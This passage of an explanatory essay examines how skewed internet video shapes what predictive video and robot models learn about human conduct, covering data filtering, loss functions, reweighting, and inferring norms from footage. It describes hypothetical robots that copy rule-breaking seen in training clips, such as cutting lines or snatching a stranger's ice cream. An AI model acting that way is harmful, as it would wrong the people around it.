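Developers also disagree about whether more motion is better. *MAGI-1* favors moderate motion. *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control* (2025) removed the 30% of first-person videos with the most motion, because a swinging camera made it hard to learn what the hands were doing. *PrimeSim* includes fewer near-static clips but doesn't exclude them, and assesses motion separately for each type of robot and camera setup. In its data that pairs video with actions, *Cosmos 3* keeps idle stretches and records how long they last, so that developers can choose the balance of idle and active footage later. A similar record for ordinary video would let them keep footage of a driver waiting at a light while dropping slideshows.

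Filters that don't measure motion can also remove clips of people waiting in line. For a special collection of human movement, Cosmos-Predict2.5's developers accepted a clip only if no frame showed more than eight people. That rule would exclude a clip showing nine people in line at an ice-cream stand, however much they moved.

### Choosing how often the model sees each kind

After filtering, developers decide how much of each kind of video to use. For the first Cosmos collection, they aimed for 20% nature, 16% hands and objects, 11% driving, 10% human motion and activity, and smaller or similar shares of other categories. They then showed the model more human action and fewer landscapes. These categories are based on a video's subject, regardless of whether anyone in it behaves well, so doubling the share of driving videos doubles both the careful and the reckless driving.

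The balance can still shift if different categories of video show different conduct. Assran and colleagues drew just under a third of V-JEPA 2's training samples from YouTube tutorials, more than from any other source. People in tutorials usually try to show the right way to do something, so this weighting probably favors approved conduct. The researchers also gave Kinetics, a research dataset of short action clips, the same weight as the curated YouTube scenes. Because Kinetics is much smaller, each of its clips appeared in training about 26 times as often as each YouTube scene.

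In a later stage of training, *Cosmos 3* takes 10.1% of its videos from extra footage of hard cases, including fast and complex human motion. This footage could restore some of the stunts that earlier filters removed, or it could equally add gymnastics and dance, which are just as hard to generate but break no rules.

### Two pictures of the road

Collection has its clearest effect on driving video, which researchers have taken from YouTube for opposite purposes. To build DoTA (Detection of Traffic Anomaly) and the Car Crash Dataset, they searched for dashcam clips of accidents because they wanted software that recognizes or anticipates a crash. A thousand five-second clips of this kind would show a thousand accidents in less than an hour and a half.

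OpenDV-YouTube, which *GenAD* (2024) introduced as part of a larger dataset, contains ordinary driving instead. It holds 1,747 hours of video, according to the survey *Is Sora a World Simulator?* (2024). Somebody who drives 300 hours a year would take nearly six years to drive that much, and many people go that long without a crash. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025), which used the collection to train a model that predicts driving video, notes that the videos usually open with about 90 seconds of introduction and close with a minute of credits. The dataset marks these segments so that developers can trim them.

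A model trained on the crash clips would predict that nearly every drive ends in a crash, while OpenDV might give a model almost no examples of accidents. Both collections come from YouTube, so knowing only that a model was trained on YouTube videos is very little help in working out what it learned about driving.

Neither picture reliably shows what people approve of. A crash label, like a dashcam's jolt sensor, doesn't show who was at fault. The long drives include plenty of lawful waiting, but presumably also cars going slightly over the speed limit, like much of the traffic around them. The people filming can cut their own lapses, but other drivers don't know they are in a video, so their driving is probably closer to normal.

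### Cameras that people wear

Developers can avoid the upload filter by giving people cameras to wear. A head-mounted camera records chores like washing dishes, whether or not anyone would find them interesting enough to upload. The best-known collection of this kind is Ego4D. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026) describes it as 3,670 hours of daily life recorded by 931 people in nine countries.

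Newer collections are much bigger but often narrower. *Cosmos 3* uses 41,300 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, more than eleven times as much as Ego4D, in 1.7 million episodes that average about a minute and a half. The episodes show people handling objects with both hands, and annotations mark the position of each hand's joints in every frame. This footage is well suited to teaching a robot to fold a shirt, but like vlogs filmed alone in a kitchen, it probably shows little of how strangers treat each other.

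Camera wearers are also not a random sample of people. Zamani and Ziaeetabar report that Ego4D's wearers are concentrated in cities and college towns, and that the pandemic skewed the footage toward time at home. Someone at home alone has few chances to cut a line or let somebody else go first.

The wearers also know they are being filmed. They agreed to it, and they can take the camera off before doing something they would rather not record. As with vlogs, misconduct is therefore probably less likely than ordinary conduct to appear in this footage. But wearers may forget about the camera after an hour or two, and habits such as rolling through stop signs may persist even when they remember it. How much wearers change their behavior is an open question.

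Very young children are a partial exception. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) trained a small model related to V-JEPA 2 on recordings from BabyView, a collection of about 868 hours of video from cameras worn on the heads of children aged 6 to 36 months. A one-year-old is unlikely to behave better for the camera, but the parents in front of it know that it is running. A father who would normally check his phone during breakfast may well leave it in his pocket.

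## What a model learns by predicting skewed footage

Predictive training pushes a model to reproduce whatever mix of behavior remains after the footage is collected, because of how developers score its predictions.

### The prediction loss

A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a model's predictions are, and training adjusts the model to make that number smaller. For models that put out probabilities, the standard loss is the *cross-entropy*:

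L = −(1/N) × Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here N is the number of training examples, xᵢ is the context (say, the first few seconds of a clip), yᵢ is what came next in that clip, and p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to yᵢ. The loss is low if the model gave a high probability to what came next.

Suppose that in some situation a share q of the training clips continue with somebody breaking a rule, and that the model gives this a probability p. Its average loss is then

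−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q. So the model does best by predicting a violation as often as the training footage shows one in that situation. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, call a model that reaches this minimum an ideal estimator, because it recovers the distribution that produced the data. They write about text, but the same mathematics applies to video.

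The formula compares the model's prediction with what the clip showed and has no term for approval. If a bystander shouts at someone cutting in line, the model has to predict the shout like everything else in the clip.

The training loss has no term for life outside the footage. Suppose 54.4% of the clips show a violation, while only 1% of acts in real life break a rule. A model that predicts 54.4% has an average loss of 0.69, and one that predicts 1% has a loss of 2.51. Training would therefore push the second model away from the correct real-life rate.

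Some video models don't output explicit probabilities. Many generators learn to remove noise from clips, and a perfectly trained one would produce each kind of continuation in the same proportions as the footage. A model that makes a single prediction and is scored on squared error does best by predicting the average. If a man may or may not fall off a ladder, it produces a blur of the two outcomes. These losses also don't measure whether people approve of the behavior in the footage.

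### When context contains the skew

Suppose 600 of 1,000 clips of people at shop counters come from fail compilations, and 90% of those 600 show a violation such as cutting the line. (The 90% figure is made up, and real fail compilations mostly show accidents.) The other 400 clips come from routine recordings, and 1% of them show a violation. In total, 540 + 4 = 544 clips show a violation, or 54.4% of all the clips.

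A model that can't tell the two sources apart does best by predicting 54.4% every time. A model that can tell them apart predicts 90% for one and 1% for the other, which cuts its average loss from 0.69 to 0.22. Training therefore strongly favors learning the cues that separate the sources, such as added text, music or quick cuts, even if nobody labels the sources. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) points out that when a hidden variable, such as the source here, governs a sequence, predicting the sequence well amounts to Bayesian inference about that variable.

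The skew may then do little harm. If the opening frames clearly come from a routine recording, the 600 fail clips barely affect the prediction, so the context contains the skew. The skew leaks when the opening could have come from either source:

P(violation | scene) = P(fail compilation | scene) × 0.90 + P(routine recording | scene) × 0.01

The table gives the best prediction for scenes that are more or less typical of fail compilations.

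| Share of fail clips with such a scene, relative to the share of routine clips | Predicted chance of a violation |
|---|---|
| 10 times as large | 84% |
| Equal | 54% |
| One tenth | 13% |
| One hundredth | 2.3% |

Even a scene ten times as typical of routine recordings gets a prediction of 13%, so the context must provide very strong evidence to lower the prediction to about 1%.

A robot's camera view may not clearly distinguish an ordinary scene from the start of a prank clip. Suppose a robot in an ice-cream shop sees a customer from behind, in good light, holding a cone. Many prank clips open this way, because a prank needs an ordinary scene to disrupt. The robot's view lacks the title, music and captions that would identify a prank clip, but their absence helps the model tell the two apart only if the training clips usually had them. If developers cropped out the text and removed the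 sound, the prank clips would look more like the robot's view.

Longer contexts make it easier to identify a text's source from a model's internal state, as Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) showed with artificial text in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They generated strings of symbols from 32 grammars, each defined by five hidden two-way choices, and trained small language models to predict the next symbol. They then tested how accurately they could identify a string's grammar from a model's internal state. Accuracy was lower after only a few symbols than after 50 or 100.

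They also put labels for the hidden choices in front of half the training strings. This lowered the loss only when the labels were also present at test time. Without labels at test time, models trained with them did worse on short prompts. Given five symbols, a model trained without labels completed the string grammatically 81% of the time, while one trained with all five labels never did. By 25 symbols, the two were about equal.

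If the same holds for video, labeling training clips "fail compilation" or "routine recording" would help a robot whose operators can supply the "routine recording" label while it works. If they leave the label out, the robot's model might be worse at inferring the source from a few frames than if it had been trained without labels. But Higuchi's models were small, and the grammars were much simpler than street scenes. On real web text, *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that adding each page's web address made training more efficient. This may be because the model learned which sources were useful, but a source can be useful for prediction without showing conduct that anyone approves of.

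### Weighting clips by their chance of being recorded

Developers could instead try to correct the skew by giving rarely recorded conduct more weight. If clip i had a chance rᵢ of getting into the footage, its term in the loss is multiplied by 1/rᵢ:

weighted loss = −Σᵢ (1/rᵢ) log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) / Σᵢ (1/rᵢ)

In the earlier ice-cream example, the 5 clips of line-cutting get a weight of 2 each, and the 10 or so clips of orderly buying get a weight of 1,000 each. The weighted totals are 10 and 10,000, which restores line-cutting's real-life rate of 0.1%. *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026) traces the method to survey sampling, where Horvitz and Thompson introduced it in 1952.

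Survey researchers often know the chance of selecting each person because they designed the survey. Internet video has no such design, so researchers would have to estimate these chances, and their estimates can fail if they leave out something that drives selection. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated heart patients. Doctors tested only some of the patients, based on their recorded features and one other factor. Weights based on the recorded features alone made no difference to the predictions. Weights based on the true chances of being tested improved them substantially, to a score of 0.638, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

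Much of what determines whether someone uploads a clip is also missing from the footage. Whether a man posts a clip of his friend snatching a cone may depend on how drunk they were, or on whether the victim threatened to call the police after the recording ended. Two clips with nearly identical frames could therefore need very different weights.

Large weights also make the result unstable. With only 10 clips of orderly buying, there could easily have been 7 or 13 by chance, and each added or missing clip changes the estimate by 1,000 purchases. An odd detail in one clip, such as a customer in a wedding dress, would be counted 1,000 times. Weighting can't supply conduct that nobody recorded. *Generative Flows for Potential Outcomes and Counterfactuals* (2025) notes the same limit for medical treatments that some kinds of patients never received.

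When developers of video models adjust how often a model sees different clips, they usually go by subject, as the developers of the first Cosmos model did. *Goku* (2025) describes a similar scheme for another video generator, in which software tagged each clip's subject from four frames. Balancing subjects doesn't estimate how likely anyone was to film a given act, so it can't replace these weights.

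Even if the footage were weighted perfectly to correct its skew, the model would learn only how often people do something in real life. If eight out of ten people in an office leave dirty mugs in the shared sink, the model would predict that a person leaves one 80% of the time, even if everyone resents it.

### Predicting anger without avoiding its cause

A model could represent people's disapproval accurately and still produce the conduct they disapprove of. Suppose that it has learned that customers get angry at line-cutters. (Whether footage contains enough information to learn this is a separate question.) The probability that a clip shows line-cutting followed by anger is a product of two factors:

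P(cutting and anger | scene) = P(cutting | scene) × P(anger | cutting, scene)

The loss pushes each factor toward its value in the footage. If 54% of the clips show someone cutting the line and 80% of those go on to show angry customers, the ideal model generates videos with the same two frequencies. Its understanding of anger is entirely in the second factor, the probability of anger given cutting, so improving it makes the faces and voices more realistic but doesn't make cutting any rarer.

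Signs of disapproval can even lead a model to predict more violations. People put up a sign saying "Please wash your mug" mostly in kitchens where colleagues leave theirs dirty. A model trained on footage of many office kitchens might therefore predict more dirty mugs when there is a sign above the sink. That would be a good prediction based on a correct reading of the sign, but a robot that copied the predicted behavior would leave mugs unwashed despite the sign.

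Experiments on language models have found a similar gap between what a model represents and what it tends to output, though for plausibility rather than approval. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested five models on pairs of sentences such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations could often tell which sentences were plausible. But the probability a model gave a sentence depended heavily on other things, such as how common its words were. The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, at between 0.57 and 0.95, while people's plausibility ratings showed no such pattern.

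The way a question is asked can also matter. Wagner and Abend recommend asking a language model to state a probability in words, instead of calculating it from how likely the model is to produce each answer. A video-language model might correctly answer that few customers cut the line, while a generator trained on the same footage shows line-cutting in half of its videos. A system's answers about what people usually do, or what they object to, are therefore a poor test of what it will generate.

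### When the predictor chooses actions

A policy trained by imitation has the same kind of loss, with actions in place of frames, so the loss is lowest when the policy acts as the people in the data did. Developers still have to decide how the policy picks a single action from its probabilities. If it *samples*, it takes each action in proportion to that action's probability. A robot that buys 200 ice creams a week, with a 1% chance of cutting the line each time, would cut about twice a week.

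The policy could instead always take the most likely action. In chess, this can make a model better than the people it copies. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models to predict the next move in games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. It varied the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model favor its most likely outputs more strongly the closer it is set to zero. At temperatures near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. The paper explains this as a majority vote, since weak players make different mistakes and most of them may still find the good move in a given position. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than them, apparently because its data were less diverse.

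A majority vote removes violations that are rare in the given context. A 1% or 13% chance of cutting the line becomes zero, but a 54% chance becomes 100%, so a robot in the ambiguous shop scene would cut every time. The vote also removes admirable conduct that most people don't show. In the surveillance footage of street conflicts, roughly three in four bystanders didn't intervene, so a policy that always took the most likely action would never help.

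This is a simplification, because robots choose many small movements one after another, and choosing the most likely movement at each moment doesn't always produce the most likely course of action.

Acting also creates a problem that doesn't arise when a model only watches. Ortega's team illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so in the recordings every opened box contains a prize. A model that learned from these recordings but lacks the expert's knowledge picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, though the chance is 50%, because it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it.

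The same mistake could turn one violation into a series. Take the shop scene that is a hundred times as typical of routine recordings, where the predicted chance of a violation is 2.3%. Suppose each act in a clip breaks a rule at its source's rate, independently of the others. If a person in the scene breaks a rule, the clip may well be a fail compilation, so a good predictor should raise the chance of a violation in the next act to 52%. If the robot breaks a rule because it happened to sample that action, nothing about the shop has changed. But a model that treats its own act as evidence also raises the chance to 52%, and then to 89% after a second violation.

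Ortega and colleagues propose treating the system's own actions as interventions that carry no information about the hidden source, which would keep the chance at 2.3%. They add that the problem shrinks when observations are rich enough to reveal the situation. A robot that keeps seeing bored customers and a working cash register has plenty of evidence that it isn't in a prank video.

Some recent robots get their actions from a video generator directly. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes VERA, which works in a loop:

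1. A video model receives the latest camera frames and a written instruction, and generates frames showing what should happen next.
2. A translator estimates how each point in the picture moves between those frames and works out which motor commands would produce that motion.
3. The robot carries out the commands for the first few frames, looks again and starts over.

The developers wanted a faithful translator, one that makes the robot's movements match the generated video. With their design, a simulated arm succeeded in 94% of its attempts, while with an earlier design it never succeeded. But if the generated video shows the arm snatching a stranger's cone, a faithful translator will make the arm snatch it.

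In practice, two features of VERA should make this unlikely. The instruction narrows down what the generated video shows, and the developers further trained the video model on recordings of robots, where pranks are presumably rare. Both give the model context that sets its task apart from internet clips. In *Entangle* (2026), a robot followed a generated video of hands pushing a pen holder forward and gathering three pens. Nobody had recorded a human demonstration of the task, so the robot's example came from Seedance, a general-purpose video generator.

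### Reporting bias in trained models

Experiments show that trained models carry over skews from their data, but most of these experiments used text or still images. In an early example with text, Kauf's team tested whether five language models gave the more plausible sentence in each pair a higher probability. When the alternative was impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher", the models did so in 93% to 98% of pairs. When it was merely unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny", they did so in 74% to 84%, compared with 95% for people.

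Reporting bias would explain this well. People hardly ever write about laptops buying teachers, but they write about unlikely events more often than those events happen, which makes such events look common. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation but didn't test it. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, though the largest, with 30 billion parameters, still did worse than people. That model is small by current standards, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

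*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether scale removes reporting bias in models that connect images with text. The researchers observe that someone who posts a photo is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say how many people are in it. People also rarely mention what is absent, what happened before or after, or what is to the left of what. In a web collection of 2 billion captioned images, the researchers estimated that only 0.1% of captions contained a negation that matched the picture.

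They then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with captions, which differed in size and amount of training. More computation clearly helped with counting, but hardly at all with negation and not at all with before and after. When the models had to pick the one true caption of the form "a photo of a cup that is not red" out of four, the smallest was right 11.5% of the time and the largest 12.7%. Both scored below the 25% expected from guessing because the models tended to ignore the word "not".

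Commercial models did much better. The best scored 98.5% on spatial relations and 64.7% on negation, against 100% for people. Their developers don't disclose the training data, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from better data. These models date from 2024, and current ones may well match people.

When annotators captioned 100 photos under ordinary instructions, only 2 captions contained a true negation and 2 referred to before or after. When Kamath's team asked for these explicitly, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Asking for one kind of information didn't bring out the others, and captions written by a language model had similar gaps. This matters for video because developers often replace an uploader's text with machine-written captions. Following a rule often means not doing something, and an apology only makes sense in light of what came before it,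 so a caption needs both negation and time order to describe conduct well.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, studied a related problem in images called *spurious correlations*, where a model relies on something that often appears alongside what it should recognize. One of their tests used pictures of city cars and country cars pasted onto mismatched backgrounds, such as a pickup truck on a city street next to a traffic light. Across 194 models, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.68 on ordinary photos but only 0.05 on the hardest mismatched combination. Training data mattered more than size on that combination, where models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 79% accuracy, against 54% for an unfiltered collection of similar size.

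A model that mistakes a truck for a city car because of a traffic light might also mistake an ordinary shop scene for a prank because of the camera angle. If so, a larger model wouldn't necessarily be better at keeping the skew of prank clips from affecting its predictions about ordinary scenes. However, this study didn't test video or conduct.

Results on video generators suggest that their output doesn't always match the skew of their training footage. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) found that, before any tuning to human preferences, the people in generated videos were more ethnically skewed than those in the training videos. The models also generated men far more often than women, even though women were slightly overrepresented in the training videos. One possible reason is that video generators often start from models trained on still images, which have skews of their own.

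## Whether footage shows approval without labels

A model can learn that customers get angry at line-cutters only if the footage contains the anger or something else that depends on it. The amount of such evidence varies a lot between systems, even when all their developers say they train "without labels".

### What "without labels" can mean

Nobody in these projects marks conduct as permitted or forbidden, but other people's judgments can still get into the data.

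- *Pictures alone.* V-JEPA 2 trained this way. The footage includes faces and gestures, but no sound.
- *Pictures with sound.* The model also gets horns, laughter and tone of voice. Whether it gets many words depends on the developers; for part of Cosmos 3's training, NVIDIA removed most off-camera speech.
- *Video with language.* The model gets what people say, and possibly titles and comments too. MERLOT, for instance, learned from frames together with transcribed speech.

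The phrase "without labels" is misleading when video comes with text. A driver who titles a clip "Idiot runs red light" has judged the conduct and attached that judgment to the recording. The title is effectively a norm label, although the driver may be biased or wrong. Many video-language models also include a language model trained on traffic codes and advice columns, so a correct answer about line-cutting may come entirely from text.

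*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) gives the example of a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and is stopped by somebody calling out, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The sentence conveys that the robot shouldn't pick up the mug because it belongs to Casey. A silent recording would show a person raising a hand and the robot's arm stopping, which would look the same if the mug were hot. If the recording had sound, a viewer who didn't understand the words could also tell that the voice was sharp. But the viewer would need to understand the words to learn that the rule also covers Casey's other belongings, such as a wallet.

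Even when people state a rule in words, they leave part of it unsaid. Tan and colleagues point out that someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only "Don't touch my stuff while I'm using it."

### Two villages with the same footage

Suppose two villages each have an apple tree by the road. One village forbids picking the apples, and everybody obeys. The other allows it, but the apples are sour and nobody wants them. A camera beside either tree records people walking past.

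This gives a simple argument that footage can't reveal approval:

1. In predictive training, a model learns about a village only from its footage.
2. Two villages can produce identical footage although one forbids an act and the other permits it.
3. The same training procedure, given the same footage, reaches the same conclusion.
4. Therefore, any definite conclusion about whether people may pick the apples is wrong for one of the villages.

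The argument is valid, and Bayes' rule shows what is left for the learner:

odds of a ban after the footage = odds before × P(footage | ban) / P(footage | no ban)

If the footage is equally likely either way, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The learner might still guess correctly from what it learned elsewhere, for example that in most villages it has seen, people who ignore ripe fruit are obeying a rule.

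The second premise is questionable. It seems plausible in this example because the villagers obey the ban perfectly, so nobody has a reason to object. It becomes less plausible once somebody picks an apple and gives the others a reason to object. It is less plausible still if the camera records speech, because a mother will eventually tell her son that he can't have an apple.

### Inferring what a person wants

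A well-known theorem seems to support the argument. It concerns *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to work out what a person wants from what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the explanation of behavior into two parts. A *reward function* R gives the person's wants, and a *planner* p turns wants into actions, including any mistakes and biases. Together they produce the person's policy π:

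p(R) = π

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. For example, a man who buys ice cream every day may love it and choose well, or he may hate it and choose as badly as possible. Watching him for longer wouldn't show which is true, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows what he would do in every situation.

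Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't settle such ties either. If you reverse both the man's wants and the planner, the new explanation is about as simple as the original and fits his behavior equally well. Some absurd explanations, such as that he wants nothing and just acts this way, are among the simplest. They also argue, without a full proof, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than these.

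The theorem is about one person's preferences, which are different from approval. A villager might badly want an apple and still disapprove of anyone who takes one. The theorem also assumes that the observer knows how every villager would act in every situation, which footage doesn't show. Such an observer would know that in one village the neighbors would come out shouting if somebody picked an apple. The two villages therefore differ in what people would do, even though the cameras recorded the same behavior in both.

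A version of the problem carries over, because the observer still has to interpret the shouting. It could express disapproval or enthusiasm, and a strange enough theory of the villagers would fit either reading. The learner needs some assumption about what shouting expresses, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*. They see "no reason for despair", since people often agree about what others want and so must already share some of these assumptions.

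They also compare their result to the philosopher David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. But whether the villagers disapprove of apple-picking is a fact about the villagers, so Hume's point doesn't prevent a learner from discovering it. It applies instead to whether anyone ought to respect the ban.

### Traces of approval

Approval affects how people behave, so two communities that disagree about an act will seldom produce identical footage for long. Even weak signs of disapproval can add up. Suppose bystanders visibly object to 30% of apple-picking incidents where the village forbids it and 2% where the village allows it. A learner who knows these rates starts out undecided, then sees ten separate incidents, three with objections and seven without. Each incident with an objection multiplies the odds of a ban by 0.30/0.02 = 15, and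 each one without multiplies them by 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71. After all ten, the odds are about 320 to 1 in favor of a ban.

This example depends heavily on its made-up rates. A learner needs a source for such rates and a way to recognize objections. The table shows how the main traces might appear in four kinds of clip.

| Trace | Prank: somebody snatches a stranger's ice cream | Fail: a woman slips on an icy step | Dashcam clip: another car runs a red light | Stunt: a man leaps between rooftops |
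|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuke | The victim shouts, but may be acting | A friend scolds the owner for not salting the step | The filming driver swears, unheard by the other driver | A neighbor yells "Get down!", perhaps only out of fear |
| Horn | Rare | Rare | Drivers honk in protest or as a warning | Passing drivers honk to cheer him on |
| Apology | The prankster says sorry and points to the camera | She apologizes to a man she bumped into | The driver raises a hand, which can also mean thanks | Rare |
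| Concealment | The prankster hides the camera, as one might for a surprise party | She checks whether anybody saw her | The driver speeds away | He covers his face |
| Repair | The prankster buys a new cone | She picks up her groceries | Rare unless the cars collide | Rare unless he breaks something |
| Enforcement | A guard throws the prankster out | Rare, though an ambulance may come | Police pull the driver over | Police arrest him while the crowd cheers |
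| Change near an authority | The prankster waits until the guard leaves | She slips just as often | Drivers are likelier to stop if a patrol car is there | He waits until the guard leaves |

The last row may be the most useful for a model that gets only pictures. People can postpone a prank but not a slip on the ice, so an act that becomes rare whenever a guard is near is probably one that people choose to do and the guard forbids. A learner would need many clips of similar places with and without an authority in view. It would also learn the authority's rules, which the community may not share. If every driver slows down for a patrol car and speeds up again afterward, the law forbids speeding there, but the drivers may not mind it.

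Other signs of approval or disapproval are easy to misread. Drivers sometimes honk at a car that has stopped for a pedestrian, so the person being honked at may be the one following the rule. People sometimes apologize for accidents that weren't their fault. The arrest on the rooftop is good evidence of what the law forbids, while the cheering is evidence that the crowd admires the leap, and both can be accurate.

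Laughter is an especially unreliable sign of approval. A friend who laughs while filming a fall may be enjoying the spectacle, or the thought of posting it, without thinking that anyone ought to fall. A viewer may laugh at a cruel prank that they would be furious to suffer themselves. Applause and "likes" are also unreliable, since people may like a crash video because it is a useful warning.

Injury is also an unreliable sign of disapproval, because it shows harm rather than wrongdoing. A learner that relied on it would classify skating at a public rink as disapproved when a skater breaks a wrist, and would fail to flag a man padding his expense claim.

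A model can learn a false lesson about forgiveness from staged pranks. The victim gets angry, the prankster reveals the camera, and everybody laughs. A model trained on many such clips would correctly predict that people who lose their ice cream to a prankster on video soon cheer up. But the victims in staged pranks agreed to take part, and strangers on the street who haven't agreed might stay angry.

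Selective uploading also distorts the traces of approval and disapproval in footage. Suppose a town allows skateboarding in its square, but 1 ride in 100 ends in a furious lecture from a passer-by anyway. If people are 200 times as likely to upload those rides, about two in three uploaded clips will show a lecture, and skateboarding will seem to be strictly banned there. Comments might correct this impression if most viewers side with the skateboarder, but a model that gets only pictures and sound wouldn't have them.

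Many people also express disapproval too subtly for a camera to capture. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often enforce norms through silence, avoidance or exclusion, without explaining which rule somebody broke. A man who cuts the line at a village bakery may hear nothing about it and then not get invited to the next barbecue, and no single clip would show both events.

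### Learning rules from what people give up

A learner can sometimes infer a rule without seeing any objection if it knows what people want. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems*, built software agents that do this. In their simulated world, agents eat apples, which grow more slowly when the river is dirty. Three experienced agents followed five rules, one of which required cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps and had to work out which of 68 possible rules were in force.

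The newcomer's method depends on the strong assumptions that everybody shares the same rules, knows them for certain, and follows them at least a share 1 − ε of the time, where ε is small. The newcomer also assumes that, within those rules, people sensibly pursue goals it understands. For each possible rule, it calculates how likely the others' actions would be if the rule existed, then updates its belief using Bayes' theorem.

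If an agent walks around a ripe apple on a neighbor's land, for example, it gives up food it wants, which would be odd without a rule against taking the apple. Knowing that the agent wants the apple is like knowing, in the story of the two villages, that the apples are sweet in both.

The newcomer learned most of the five rules within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learned by trial and error needed millions. It did badly on the duty to pay the cleaner, with an average confidence of only 0.4 that the duty existed. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that there was no such duty.

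By the end, the newcomer had found 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. In some runs it inferred that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty. The cleaners never let the river get that dirty, so the newcomer had no examples of anyone moving in those conditions. Some of its other errors were real rules with a slightly different threshold.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews other ways to detect prohibitions when nobody visibly enforces them, including one that uses past compliance to estimate how likely a prohibition is. Any such method needs a representative record of how often people comply, which internet video doesn't provide.

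Selective uploading can reverse a learner's conclusion about whether a rule exists. Suppose a learner assumes that 5% of customers cut the line if there is a rule against it and 30% do if there isn't, while only 1% actually cut. Thirty customers picked at random would probably all wait their turn. Each one multiplies the odds of a rule by 0.95/0.70, so a learner starting from even odds ends up at about 9,500 to 1 in favor. Now suppose that people are 200 times as likely to upload line-cutting, so that 20 out of 30 clips show it. Each of those 20 clips multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.30, and the learner ends up at more than 100 trillion to 1 against the rule.

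Under these assumptions, the learner reaches the opposite conclusion once line-cutting exceeds about 15% of the clips, which happens when people are 17 times as likely to upload it. More clips would then make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

A better-designed learner could allow for selection by treating the chance that line-cutting is recorded, relative to the chance that waiting is, as unknown. It would then stop drawing conclusions from how often people cut the line and rely more on how others respond when somebody does. Oldenburg and Tan left punishment and praise out of their experiments but suggest adding them, since a sanction is evidence that a norm exists.

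Footage full of violations has an advantage for a learner that watches responses, because ten clips of line-cutting may contain several objections while a thousand clips of orderly lines may contain none. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relied on the same idea in *NormGym*, a test in which AI agents have to discover a community's hidden norm. They made sure that at least one established member broke the norm in every learning session, so that newcomers would see informative evidence. Footage that greatly exaggerates how common line-cutting is could therefore reveal more about whether people approve of it than an unbiased sample of the same length, as long as the responses are genuine and haven't been edited out.

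### Whether AI agents use this evidence

Results from *NormGym* suggest that current AI systems often fail to use such evidence even when it is very clear. The newcomer, run by a language model, enters a simulated café, shop or similar place with an arbitrary rule, such as a particular shape for the line at the counter. When someone breaks the rule, a red X appears on them for one step. After 200 steps of learning, the newcomer must complete two errands without breaking the rule, when the shortest route would break it.

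The best model managed this in 55.3% of attempts. The models, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, sometimes changed their behavior after receiving a red X themselves, but made little use of what others did or of the X's others received. This is discouraging for learning from video, because a model that only watches recordings can't break a rule and get a red X of its own. Li and colleagues found that training models to predict which actions the norm permits, for themselves and for others, helped somewhat but did little to make them learn from others' behavior.

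Agents also have trouble telling a rule from a habit. Wynn and colleagues had a newcomer join a group of language models that answered hard questions together. The group shared its reasoning only with members who followed a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol. In some runs the group had habits that nobody enforced, like using the made-up word "velmish". The newcomers copied the habits along with the rule, even when the researchers penalized needless copying.

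Both teams chose rules that the models couldn't already know. Models have read a great deal about waiting in line, so they may need much less evidence to recognize that cutting is wrong. The experiments also tested what language models learn during a session, which may differ from what a video model learns over millions of clips. Still, they show that a capable model can fail to make good use of signs of approval even when those signs are present, public and immediate.

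### How people infer approval

People clearly learn many norms without anyone labeling each act, but they don't fully separate frequency from approval. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 2,671 participants in total. In five of them, people read short scenarios about conduct such as talking in a library, cheating on a test or stealing a coworker's lunch, and rated how much most people would approve. The researchers then told them that either 20% or 80% of the people in the scenario were doing it, and asked for the rating again.

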